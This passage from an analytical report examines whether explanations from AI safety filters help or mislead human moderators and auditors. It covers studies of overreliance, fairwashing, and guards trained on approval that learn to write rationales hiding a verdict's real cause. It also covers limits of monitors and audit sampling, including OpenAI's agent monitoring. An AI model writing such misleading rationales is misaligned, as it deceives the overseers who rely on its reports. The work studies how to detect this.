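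Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on a system depends on how likely they think it is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. An explanation can make people think the system is more likely to be right even if it gives them no good reason to think so.

An explanation may increase people's reliance on a filter just by being there. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely analyse each explanation, because that takes effort. Instead they form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the presence of explanations improves that impression. This would account for Bansal and colleagues' finding that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The study in which people trusted placebo explanations about as much as genuine ones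 also supports their argument. A reasoning guard writes a rationale for every verdict, so the presence of a rationale cannot help a moderator tell a wrong verdict from a right one.

Length has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the probability that a language model's answers were correct. One set of experiments varied the length of the explanations. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none.

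Longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, both barely better than chance. The participants mostly lacked specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they had little to check a long explanation against. A moderator who knows the policy well might do better. Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence here, not reliance.

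The other proposed cause is the effort of checking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of getting the answer right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For example, when the task is to answer a question about a passage, checking the AI's argument still requires reading the passage, so people may accept the AI's answer without checking it.

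Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with a total of 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path, and when its answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, people who saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the exit. On the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Solving a maze that large takes a lot of work, but following a highlighted path to see whether it hits a wall is comparatively easy. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. Written directions such as "left, up, right, up" took more effort to check than a highlighted path because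 people had to trace them on the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones earned them more money.

A simplified version of this account is that a reviewer checks a verdict when

e × d × L > c

where e is the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the verdict is wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, L is how much the reviewer cares about catching it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a reviewer thinks that catching a mistake is worth five minutes' work and that checking always reveals one. If 20% of verdicts are wrong, it is worth spending up to 60 seconds on each check, but if 1% are wrong, only 3 seconds. An explanation can encourage checking by making it quicker or more likely to reveal a mistake. It can also discourage checking, because if it makes the filter seem more competent, the reviewer's estimate of e falls.

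The mazes were an unusually favourable case for explanations, since every wrong answer came with a visible error in the path. Some of a filter's mistakes are almost as easy to check. A moderator who reads "The user requests instructions for killing" can compare it with the question about the stalled process in a few seconds. But if the filter wrongly allows a long conversation, its rationale might be "The conversation contains no request for violence", which the moderator could check only by reading the whole conversation. If explanations help by making mistakes easy to check, they should help reviewers more with wrongful blocks than with missed harm.

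### Making people think first

If people accept wrong answers because they do not stop to think, an interface could make them stop. Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

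Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence when it was uncertain. Others decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. "Delayed" combines the last three designs.

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Delayed suggestion and explanation |
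|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Delaying the suggestion clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same as with immediate suggestions, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to about 67%.

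Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three delayed designs, so their results do not show that deciding first works better than waiting or clicking. They also had no group that saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, so they could not measure the effect of the explanations. People rated the delayed designs as more complex, and the more they liked or trusted the system, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. An operator who chooses the interface moderators prefer might therefore choose the one that leads to the most overreliance.

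These designs would slow down a busy moderation team. If moderators have to decide before seeing the filter's verdict, the verdict saves them no work. A 30-second wait is longer than many moderators spend on a post. Operators could reserve these designs for serious cases or for a random sample of verdicts. The random sample would also show what moderators decide without help.

### Showing evidence and admitting doubt

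An interface can also make it easier for people to check the material behind the verdict. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this with 208 people and an AI system that judged factual claims. Each person saw eight claims, and the AI was wrong about half of them. Beside each verdict, participants could click to open two documents the AI had used. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

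| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty | No written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

People rejected most of the wrong verdicts in every group, and written explanations did not significantly change how often they used right or wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people also have access to the evidence. But every participant had that access, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence helped. People may also have been more careful because they had up to five minutes for each claim and could reject a verdict without working out the right answer.

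Written reasons made people less likely to open all the evidence. This did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the reasons summarized the documents well enough. It could do more harm if moderators read a filter's rationale instead of the conversation, since the rationale may leave out the part that the filter misread. The interface could show the full message and the relevant policy clause beside the rationale, and highlight the passage that the rationale refers to. An allowed message may have no such passage, so the moderator would still have to read all of it.

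Another remedy is to tell people when the AI is unsure. Steyvers and colleagues had language models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", whatever the model's real confidence. They then analysed only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence score. In those responses, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they could better tell right answers from wrong ones. But the answers participants gave themselves on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People who doubted an answer often did not know enough to find a better one. A moderator who doubts a filter's verdict may do better, because there is usually only one alternative.

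Bansal and colleagues tried a related design, in which the AI gave reasons for only its top answer when it was confident and for its top two answers when it was not. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI also made some mistakes with high confidence, and this design does not warn people about those. Neither approach will work with a filter like GuardReasoner-VL, whose scores were nearly all zero or one.

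Explanations may also help when they let people compare the AI's reasoning with their own. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Moritz von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations that showed how the two differed helped people decide what to delegate to the AI. A moderator reviewing a filter's decisions could record their own reading of a message before seeing the filter's rationale, and the review screen could then show the two side by side. A moderator who wrote "wants to close a program" would easily notice that the filter's reading was "wants to kill".

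### Tests with professional moderators

Most of these experiments used members of the public working on unfamiliar tasks. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, whose work is much closer to reviewing a filter's verdicts. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, which the interface labelled as reported for possible harm. They saw 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tagged phrases. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanizing comparison.

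In each set, the system had wrongly flagged 10% of the posts as breaking the rules. Another 10% did break the rules but came with a wrong explanation in the conditions with explanations. The remaining 80% were real violations with correct explanations.

Moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds per post. Tagged phrases cut this by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, while the policy rule made no difference. With tags, 36% of moderators became significantly faster, 12% became slower and the rest did not change significantly. All those who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, when they may still have been getting used to the material.

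Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, even on posts that were wrongly flagged or had wrong explanations. This is the most encouraging result for explanations of filters, because professional moderators worked faster without becoming noticeably more likely to accept wrong verdicts. In a survey afterwards, 60% said they had used the tags consistently. Only 8% said the same of the policy rules, and 80% said they had looked at the rules only when in doubt. Several moderators stressed that they still had to read the posts for context.

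The moderators may have resisted wrong explanations because they knew the rules well. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment by Han Wang and colleagues (2023) in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful. It also helped that the posts were text a moderator could read in seconds, which made the explanations quick to check. Checking an explanation of a long chatbot conversation would take much more effort.

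The explanations were also better than a real filter's would be. Calabrese and colleagues based them on human annotations, because the best model available at the time had an F1 score of only 52.96% at producing them. They measured accuracy against crowdworkers' labels that had been adapted to the platform's policy, so some of the decisions counted as moderators' mistakes may have been correct. Most importantly for a safety filter, the system's only errors in the experiment were flagging harmless posts. It never called a harmful post safe, so the results do not show whether explanations make people miss harm.

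### How often reviewers meet a mistake

In all these experiments, at least one AI verdict in ten was wrong. A good filter makes mistakes much less often, but the error rate a reviewer sees depends on which verdicts they review. Suppose a filter judges 100,000 messages, 500 of them harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones (again, invented figures).

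| Verdicts under review | Total | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked messages | 1,445 | 995 | 69% |
| Allowed messages | 98,555 | 50 | 0.05% |

About 1% of the filter's verdicts are wrong, but more than two thirds of its blocks are, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones. Someone who reviews blocked messages will therefore often see mistakes, as participants did in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Missed harmful messages are much rarer among allowed messages, and a reviewer checking a random sample at the Snapchat moderators' pace of about 200 an hour will come across one about every ten hours.

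The experiments are therefore a better guide to reviewing blocks than to finding missed harm. Mistakes among blocked messages are common enough to justify checking, and the moderator can usually compare the explanation with something in the message. A reviewer of allowed messages who finds nothing wrong for hours has little reason to keep checking carefully, especially when given a reassuring rationale. Overreliance may therefore be worse with allowed messages than in the experiments. Professional training and responsibility for the outcome might counteract this, but Calabrese and colleagues' study does not test that either, because its moderators expected every post to be potentially harmful.

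An operator could measure how explanations affect moderators' reliance on the filter by planting known mistakes among the verdicts they review, including harmful messages marked as allowed. Only one of two randomly assigned groups of moderators would see explanations. If one verdict in 50 were a planted mistake, a moderator who spent 18 seconds on each verdict would meet one about every 15 minutes. If the decisions are independent, about 40 planted mistakes per group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 80% in the share that moderators accept, but detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 per group.

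Planting mistakes may also make moderators more careful, because it raises the error rate they experience and lets the operator tell them what they missed. This is useful if the operator continues the practice, but a short trial could underestimate how much moderators rely on the filter when no mistakes are planted. Operators could reduce this problem by planting mistakes less often over a longer period.

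## Misleading explanations and how they arise

An explanation can unintentionally lead reviewers to accept wrong verdicts, as when a guard's rationale leaves out what influenced the verdict. The company that runs a filter usually also supplies the explanations, and it wants people to trust the filter. It may design an explanation to mislead, or pick the most reassuring of several that match the filter's behavior about equally well. Training can also produce misleading explanations unintentionally if it rewards those that people approve of.

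### Explanations designed to mislead

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that experts would reject, then tried to explain it in ways that would make them accept it. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers showed 47 law students the 37 facts on record about each defendant and asked which a model should use and which it should ignore. All the students said it should ignore race and gender. The facts they most wanted it to use were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

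Lakkaraju and Bastani then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model made of if-then rules that relied on race and gender and ignored both facts about the defendant's record. The model was 83% accurate on cases held back from training. Because its rules were readable, the researchers could also find out what people thought of the model when they knew how it worked.

The researchers explained the model with software that searches for short rules to reproduce a model's predictions. They changed the search so that it could exclude some facts and favour others, and produced three sets of rules, called surrogates. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

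| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Most students whose explanations did not mention race or gender were willing to deploy a model that used both. The reasons students gave depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. When race was missing, they apparently assumed the model did not use it, although the instructions warned that the explanations showed only correlations. With about ten students per version, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be.

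The surrogates could leave out race and still match the model because other facts carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani give zip codes as an example. They also prove that a surrogate can match a model on every case and still mislead. In the proof, a permitted fact and a forbidden one always have the same value, but the model uses only the forbidden one and the surrogate uses only the permitted one. Similarly, suppose a filter blocks prompts from one country, and in the test data everyone from that country, and no one else, uses a particular phone app. A rule that blocks prompts from the app would match every verdict without mentioning the country.

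Developers can also make attribution methods produce misleading explanations. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which LIME and SHAP understated a model's unfairness.

### Choosing among explanations that fit

A company may be able to mislead people with explanations that are true. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank that turns down a woman's loan application. The bank correctly tells her that the model would have approved the loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less money. It does not tell her that the model would also have approved it if she had been a man.

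*Fairwashing* automates this kind of choice for surrogates. Its software looks for rule lists that minimize

(1 − β) × share of cases on which the list and the model disagree + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive prediction. A higher β favours lists that look fairer, even if they match the model less well. The researchers generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 combinations of settings, giving up to 600 candidates per dataset. They kept the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, then chose the one that matched the model best.

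The chosen list matched the predictions of a model that identifies high earners from census data for 90.8% of people. The model's rate of high-income predictions differed between men and women by 13 percentage points, while the list's differed by only 5.8. A tool that ranks facts by importance put gender second for the model and last for the list. The trick worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where the chosen list matched the model for only 74.8% of people, which an auditor might have questioned.

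Aïvodji and colleagues later repeated the experiment on four datasets with several model types. Their surrogates were less than half as unfair as the models, with fidelity above 81% on the hardest dataset and above 96% on the easiest. The earlier paper had found slightly lower fidelity on people outside the group the explanation was made for, which might have revealed the manipulation. In the new experiments, the surrogates matched the models about as well on people outside that group, and also matched other models trained for the same task. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that changes in fidelity alone are not a workable way to detect manipulation.

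Unfairness can be even easier to hide in a filter, because filters block few prompts. In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are in non-native English, and the filter blocks these three times as often as the rest.

| | Blocked by the filter | Blocked by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts in non-native English | 120 (12%) | 40 (4%) |
| 9,000 other prompts | 360 (4%) | 360 (4%) |

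If the surrogate differs from the filter only on the 80 missing blocks, they agree on 99.2% of prompts. The surrogate also reproduces 83% of the filter's blocks, so reporting agreement on blocked prompts separately would not expose the problem. Reporting it separately for each group would, because the surrogate reproduces only 40 of the 120 blocks on non-native English. The smallest loss of fidelity that removes the difference between the groups is

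share of prompts from the smaller group × difference in block rates

which here is 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.8%. The smaller the group, the less fidelity it costs to hide how the filter treats it.

Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much unfairness varies across all high-fidelity surrogates. If surrogates that match a filter on 99% of prompts show differences between the groups ranging from zero to nine points, an auditor would learn almost nothing about the filter's fairness from a single surrogate that shows no difference.

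People can also select a misleading explanation in good faith. Martens and colleagues note that SHAP's approximate version can mark different features as important on two runs with different random numbers. An engineer who gets two sets of highlights may keep the more sensible one and dismiss the other as noise, even though the dismissed set may have pointed to a real fault.

### Training that rewards approval

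Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training makes the language model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) points out that the reward model and human judges have access only to the text, so neither can check whether an explanation matches how the language model reached its answer.

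Suppose a guard blocks the question about the stalled process because of the word "kill". The rationale "The question contains the word 'kill'" would have fidelity, but few people would approve of it because it makes the mistake obvious. More would approve of "Stopping system processes can disable security software", so training on approval favours that rationale, and the guard can learn to write it without changing its verdict. When a verdict is right, people are more likely to approve of the real reason, so training has less to change. Training on approval therefore tends to distort explanations most where they would have revealed a fault.

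According to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human preferences made a model better at convincing people but not at its task. They called this "unintended sophistry" because it was a by-product of ordinary training.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) studied written reasoning by giving models questions containing cues that could sway their answers. It then compared responses that admitted a cue's influence with responses that gave the same answer to the same question without admitting it. GPT-4o, acting as a reward model, preferred the responses that did not admit the influence 63% of the time for one reasoning model and 71% for another. Some prompts had told the models not to be influenced, so GPT-4o may have been penalising an admitted breach of instructions. But the preference was still strong for two cues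 that came with no such instruction.

AI judges can also be poor at telling correct explanations from incorrect ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) had three language models rate explanations of denied requests. An explanation was valid if changing the facts it stated would get the request allowed. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations high marks for correctness, and these marks barely separated valid explanations from invalid ones (AUC between 0.56 and 0.62). The judges did better when asked specifically whether the changes would work, with AUCs of 0.97, 0.92 and 0.67. A developer who rewards reasons that seem correct would therefore reward most explanations, whether or not they were valid. Rewarding predictions that someone can check might work better.

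*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges that handle both images and text. When answers came with plausible explanations, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points, but their overall accuracy fell by less than two points on average. Training a model to satisfy such a judge would reward explanations that make wrong answers look right, and a developer who tracked only the judge's accuracy could easily miss the problem.

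*Truthful or Fabricated?* suggests giving the reward model an attribution as well as the text, so that it can penalize explanations that omit something influential. How well this works depends on how faithful the attribution is. *Why2Speak* (2026) tried to reward fidelity directly, by measuring how much a model's decisions changed when its written reasoning was altered. Fidelity did not measurably improve, possibly because a model could earn this reward by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever its content.

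### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Language models can argue for a wrong verdict well enough to change people's minds. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied 589 people who rated the truth of statements on a five-point scale before and after an AI's verdict. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the phrases "This is true because" and "This is false because", whether or not the claim was right. Similarly, a guard that has misjudged a prompt and must still write a rationale has to justify a wrong verdict.

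A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were not protected, and tended to believe false headlines slightly more when an explanation supported them. Explanations for false headlines were less effective when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons, but this made no significant difference for true headlines.

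Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may partly be because people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to raise their ratings when an AI agrees with them. The researchers kept only the highest-ranked explanations, so typical ones might be less persuasive.

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, asked 162 participants to judge questions they could hardly check, such as whether a person had a high risk of stroke or whether water was safe to drink. A supposed AI system then offered a prediction. The predictions were random, and the researchers selected cases so that half were right.

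Some participants also saw an explanation drawn from real data. One attributed a woman's low predicted risk of stroke to the fact that 86.36% of people with similar values also had a low risk. The figure was true, but it played no part in the prediction, and the explanation omitted the number of similar people. The software selected explanations for how convincing they would be. If fewer than 60% of similar cases supported a prediction, it left out the percentage and listed values that would supposedly have changed the prediction.

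When participants' first answer differed from the system's, explanations multiplied their odds of switching to its answer by 2.18. If 25% would have switched without an explanation, about 42% would switch with one. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.04 to 4.56. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and said they trusted the system more, although its answers were no more accurate than a coin toss. A moderator without training in chemistry would be in a similar position if a filter allowed a technical question because it "describes only a standard industrial process".

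Explanations can do other kinds of damage. Martens and colleagues warn that confusing explanations may put people off a useful system, and that others may reveal private data or trade secrets. Even an accurate explanation can help attackers. In their example, a card company that says it flagged a payment because it was a round amount teaches fraudsters to avoid round amounts. A filter's operator can also use this risk as an excuse to leave out embarrassing factors.

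### Testing the defences

One defence is to require the company to fix its explanation method, settings and test data in advance and publish the results, whatever they are. It could then no longer generate 600 rule lists and show the most flattering one. But it might have tried several methods privately before committing to one, or adjusted the filter to look good under the chosen method. A fixed method can also be misleading. For example, Sadeghi and colleagues' software applied the same procedure, including the rule for dropping weak percentages, to every prediction. A guard trained on approval would also meet this requirement, because it is trained before anyone uses it.

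Another defence is to have an independent party produce the explanations. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, an outsider who chose the surrogate with the highest fidelity would have picked the one that included race and gender, though by only 0.7 points. The researchers also let six other students explore the model with software that could show how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the model. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people are harder to mislead when they choose what to ask about a model.

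An outside auditor still depends on the company for access to the filter, and the company could answer the auditor's queries with a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests a way to catch this by looking for inconsistencies with a second source of data. In experiments on census data, the method detected 80% of cases in which the company had altered decisions at random, but only 57% of those in which it had shifted scores. Being independent also does not help an auditor who asks the guard for its rationales if the guard learned to write them to win approval.

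The most direct defence is to plant a flaw in a filter and check whether the explanations reveal it. An outsider would add the flaw to one copy of the filter, for example by making it block too many prompts in non-native English, and confirm that this changes the verdicts. The company would then use its usual process to explain both the flawed copy and a sound one. As in the blind comparison of sound and unsound filters suggested earlier, reviewers would not know which copy had the flaw. The sound copy is needed because reviewers who distrusted every filter would otherwise get a perfect score.

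Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment covers only half of this test, because it included a flawed model but no sound one. Its result still limits how strongly their most misleading type of explanation could count as evidence that a model is sound. Explanations of that type convinced 88% of readers that an untrustworthy model was fit to deploy. Even if they convinced every reader when the model was sound, someone who was 80% confident in a model beforehand should be only about 82% confident after finding the explanation convincing.

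*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) planted influences in a similar way. It changed the labels attached to summaries that language models were judging, and found that the models' explanations were often rationalizations rather than faithful accounts of their decisions. Two countermeasures, including a more structured way of prompting for reasons, reduced the problem, but the paper gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries.

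The flawed-filter test measures what explanations reveal, so it works regardless of why they were made. Developers could, for example, run it before and after training on approval. If the share of reviewers who trusted the flawed copy rose from 30% to 60%, while its verdicts and reviewers' trust in the sound copy stayed the same, the training would have made the explanations less informative.

A company could cheat by explaining the test copies honestly and the real filter selectively, so the outsider must check that the same software explains all of them and that nobody edits the results. The outsider should also keep the choice of fault secret, or the company could prepare for it. Some of the flawed copies should miss harm instead of blocking too much, because a process that reveals a bias against non-native English may still hide a tendency to allow any harmful request that claims to be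 fiction.

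## Explanations as evidence in audits, safety cases and law

Planting a flaw in a filter requires the company's full cooperation. An auditor may more easily get the filter's log, which lists each blocked case and the reason recorded for it. European law also requires some companies to state reasons, and safety reviewers may receive them as part of a larger safety argument. Such records can expose mistakes, but an auditor needs direct tests to measure how much harm a filter misses.

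### What a log of reasons leaves out

An auditor can check whether the logged reasons cite actual policy clauses, whether similar messages get similar reasons, and whether each reason fits its message. If the filter blocked a hundred questions about computer processes and logged the reason as "instructions for killing", the auditor has found a fault without running the filter. The cause is less certain, because the logged reasons may not reflect how the filter reached its decisions.

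The log contains no information about harmful messages that the filter allowed. Suppose two filters each block the same 5,000 harmful messages in a day and give the same reasons, so their logs are identical. The first filter received 5,500 harmful messages and caught 91% of them, while the second received 50,000 and caught 10%. Recording reasons for allowed messages would add little, since a filter that mistakes a harmful message for a harmless one will usually give a reason for judging it harmless.

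### Testing recall directly

To measure recall, an auditor needs harmful and harmless cases with reliable labels. Recall rises if the filter blocks more, so the auditor should first set the threshold at which it blocks, say, 1% of harmless cases, then measure recall on cases not used to set it. The recall of two filters can be compared only at the same false-positive rate. The harmless set must also be large. If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, or 5,000 to 18,000 wrongful blocks per million harmless requests.

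*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three guard models on 13 public datasets. On average, the guards missed 46% to 59% of the cases they should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless ones. Several datasets consist of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads), which may be outside what some of these guards were built to detect. One of the guards, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a reasoning guard that did well on ordinary prompts in *TRACE*. Here it missed 49% of the cases it should have flagged, and showing this required labels from outside the guard.

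In adversarial testing, people or programs try to get harmful requests past the filter. The auditor should report how many attempts the testers made, how long they had and what access they were given, because failing to find a successful attack in one afternoon is weak evidence that none exists. Attackers do not choose their prompts at random, so no sampling formula can put an upper bound on the chance that the next one will succeed.

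Test results may also differ from behaviour in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes this difficulty for models rather than filters. Nobody can test a model in every possible situation, so OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so a test can rank systems usefully while giving the wrong rate of failure.

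### Sampling the cases a filter allowed

An auditor can estimate how much harm gets through in real use by having people rejudge a random sample of allowed cases. The reviewers should see neither the filter's verdict nor its reason. Mixing in some blocked cases stops them from guessing that the filter allowed every case.

Suppose 300 randomly chosen allowed cases contain no harmful one. If the share of harmful cases among all allowed cases is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

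(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of allowed cases are harmful. For any sample of n cases with no harmful ones, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

For a filter that handles a million cases a day and allows nearly all of them, 1% is about 10,000 harmful cases a day. The table extends the calculation to larger samples. Its fourth column assumes that the filter correctly blocks 5,000 harmful cases a day (an invented figure), and its last column uses the Snapchat moderators' pace of about 18 seconds per post.

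| Clean sample | Upper bound on harmful share | Harmful cases allowed per day, at most | Lowest recall consistent with the sample | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 83% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 98% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 99.8% | 1,500 |

A sample of 300 can thus be clean even if the filter misses two thirds of all harmful cases. The share it misses may be far lower, or even zero, but the sample cannot show that.

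The auditor must fix the sample size in advance and report the result, whatever it is. With one harmful case in 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%. A company that discarded such samples and drew new ones could soon produce a clean sample, with no harmful cases. If the true harmful share were 1%, ten attempts would yield at least one clean sample about 40% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise harm. If they notice only half of the harmful cases, the upper bound doubles to 2%. If reassuring rationales led them to accept 80% of the harm the filter missed, as in the invented review of 200 verdicts, the bound would be 5%. This is a strong argument for hiding the filter's reasons from reviewers during an audit.

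Auditors can learn more in the same review time by sampling risky groups separately. Suppose 10,000 of the million allowed cases contain encoded text. If an auditor samples 300 of these and finds none harmful, the auditor can put an upper limit of about 100 a day on harmful cases in that group, but learns nothing about the other 990,000. Messages from a single attacker may arrive in bursts, so an auditor should spread the sample over time and avoid counting several messages from one conversation as independent cases.

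In the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, probes screen most activity first, and an AI reviewer checks a random 5% of what they allow, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI samples these cases because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. If the probes missed 100 separate cases, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. But any particular case would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being included, so sampling is much better at revealing a weakness in the probes than at stopping a single dangerous act. Any estimate of how much the probes miss also depends on the AI reviewer, which could miss some of the same cases.

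### When nobody may read the traffic

Contracts and privacy policies sometimes prevent people from reading what users send. As a substitute, Faulkner and colleagues propose a separate model that uses the message and the filter's verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is right. The model learns from labeled public datasets and doesn't need access to the filter's internals or reasons.

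This method identified many errors on datasets it had not learned from. For Granite Guardian, the weakest of the three guards, the best error predictor was correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% for assuming that every verdict was right. Where the predictors gave probabilities, their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of at least 20 percentage points. Their rankings were more useful. An operator using the best ranking for each guard could have accepted between 24% and 36% of verdicts, and at most 10% of those would have been wrong.

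Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for choosing which verdicts to recheck, not for estimating how often a filter is right. To measure the error rate, someone still has to label a sample of real traffic, perhaps from users who have agreed to it. The method did much worse when privacy rules also kept the text from the predictor, which then had to work from a scrambled numerical representation of it.

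### The reasons that European law requires

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, applies to hosting services, which store material for their users. If a host removes or demotes a user's material, or suspends the account, because the material is illegal or breaks the host's terms, it must normally give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the rule, why the material breaks it, the facts relied on, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Article 17 covers a social network whose guard model removes posts, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that refuses a prompt is a host restricting its user's material.

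The EU's AI Act sets further duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of an electricity grid. Most chatbot filters are not high-risk in their own right, but a filter could fall under these duties as part of a high-risk system. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to two later dates. The earlier date generally applies to uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

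| Provision | Applies from | Main duty | Nearest it comes to requiring fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | 17 February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) | Hosts give users reasons for restrictions | The statement must give the facts relied on |
| AI Act, Article 13 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers enable the organisations using a system to interpret its output | Instructions must cover any features that help explain outputs |
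| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers build systems that people can oversee effectively | Overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2 August 2026, but see below | Organisations explain certain decisions to the people affected | The explanation must cover the system's role and the decision's main elements |

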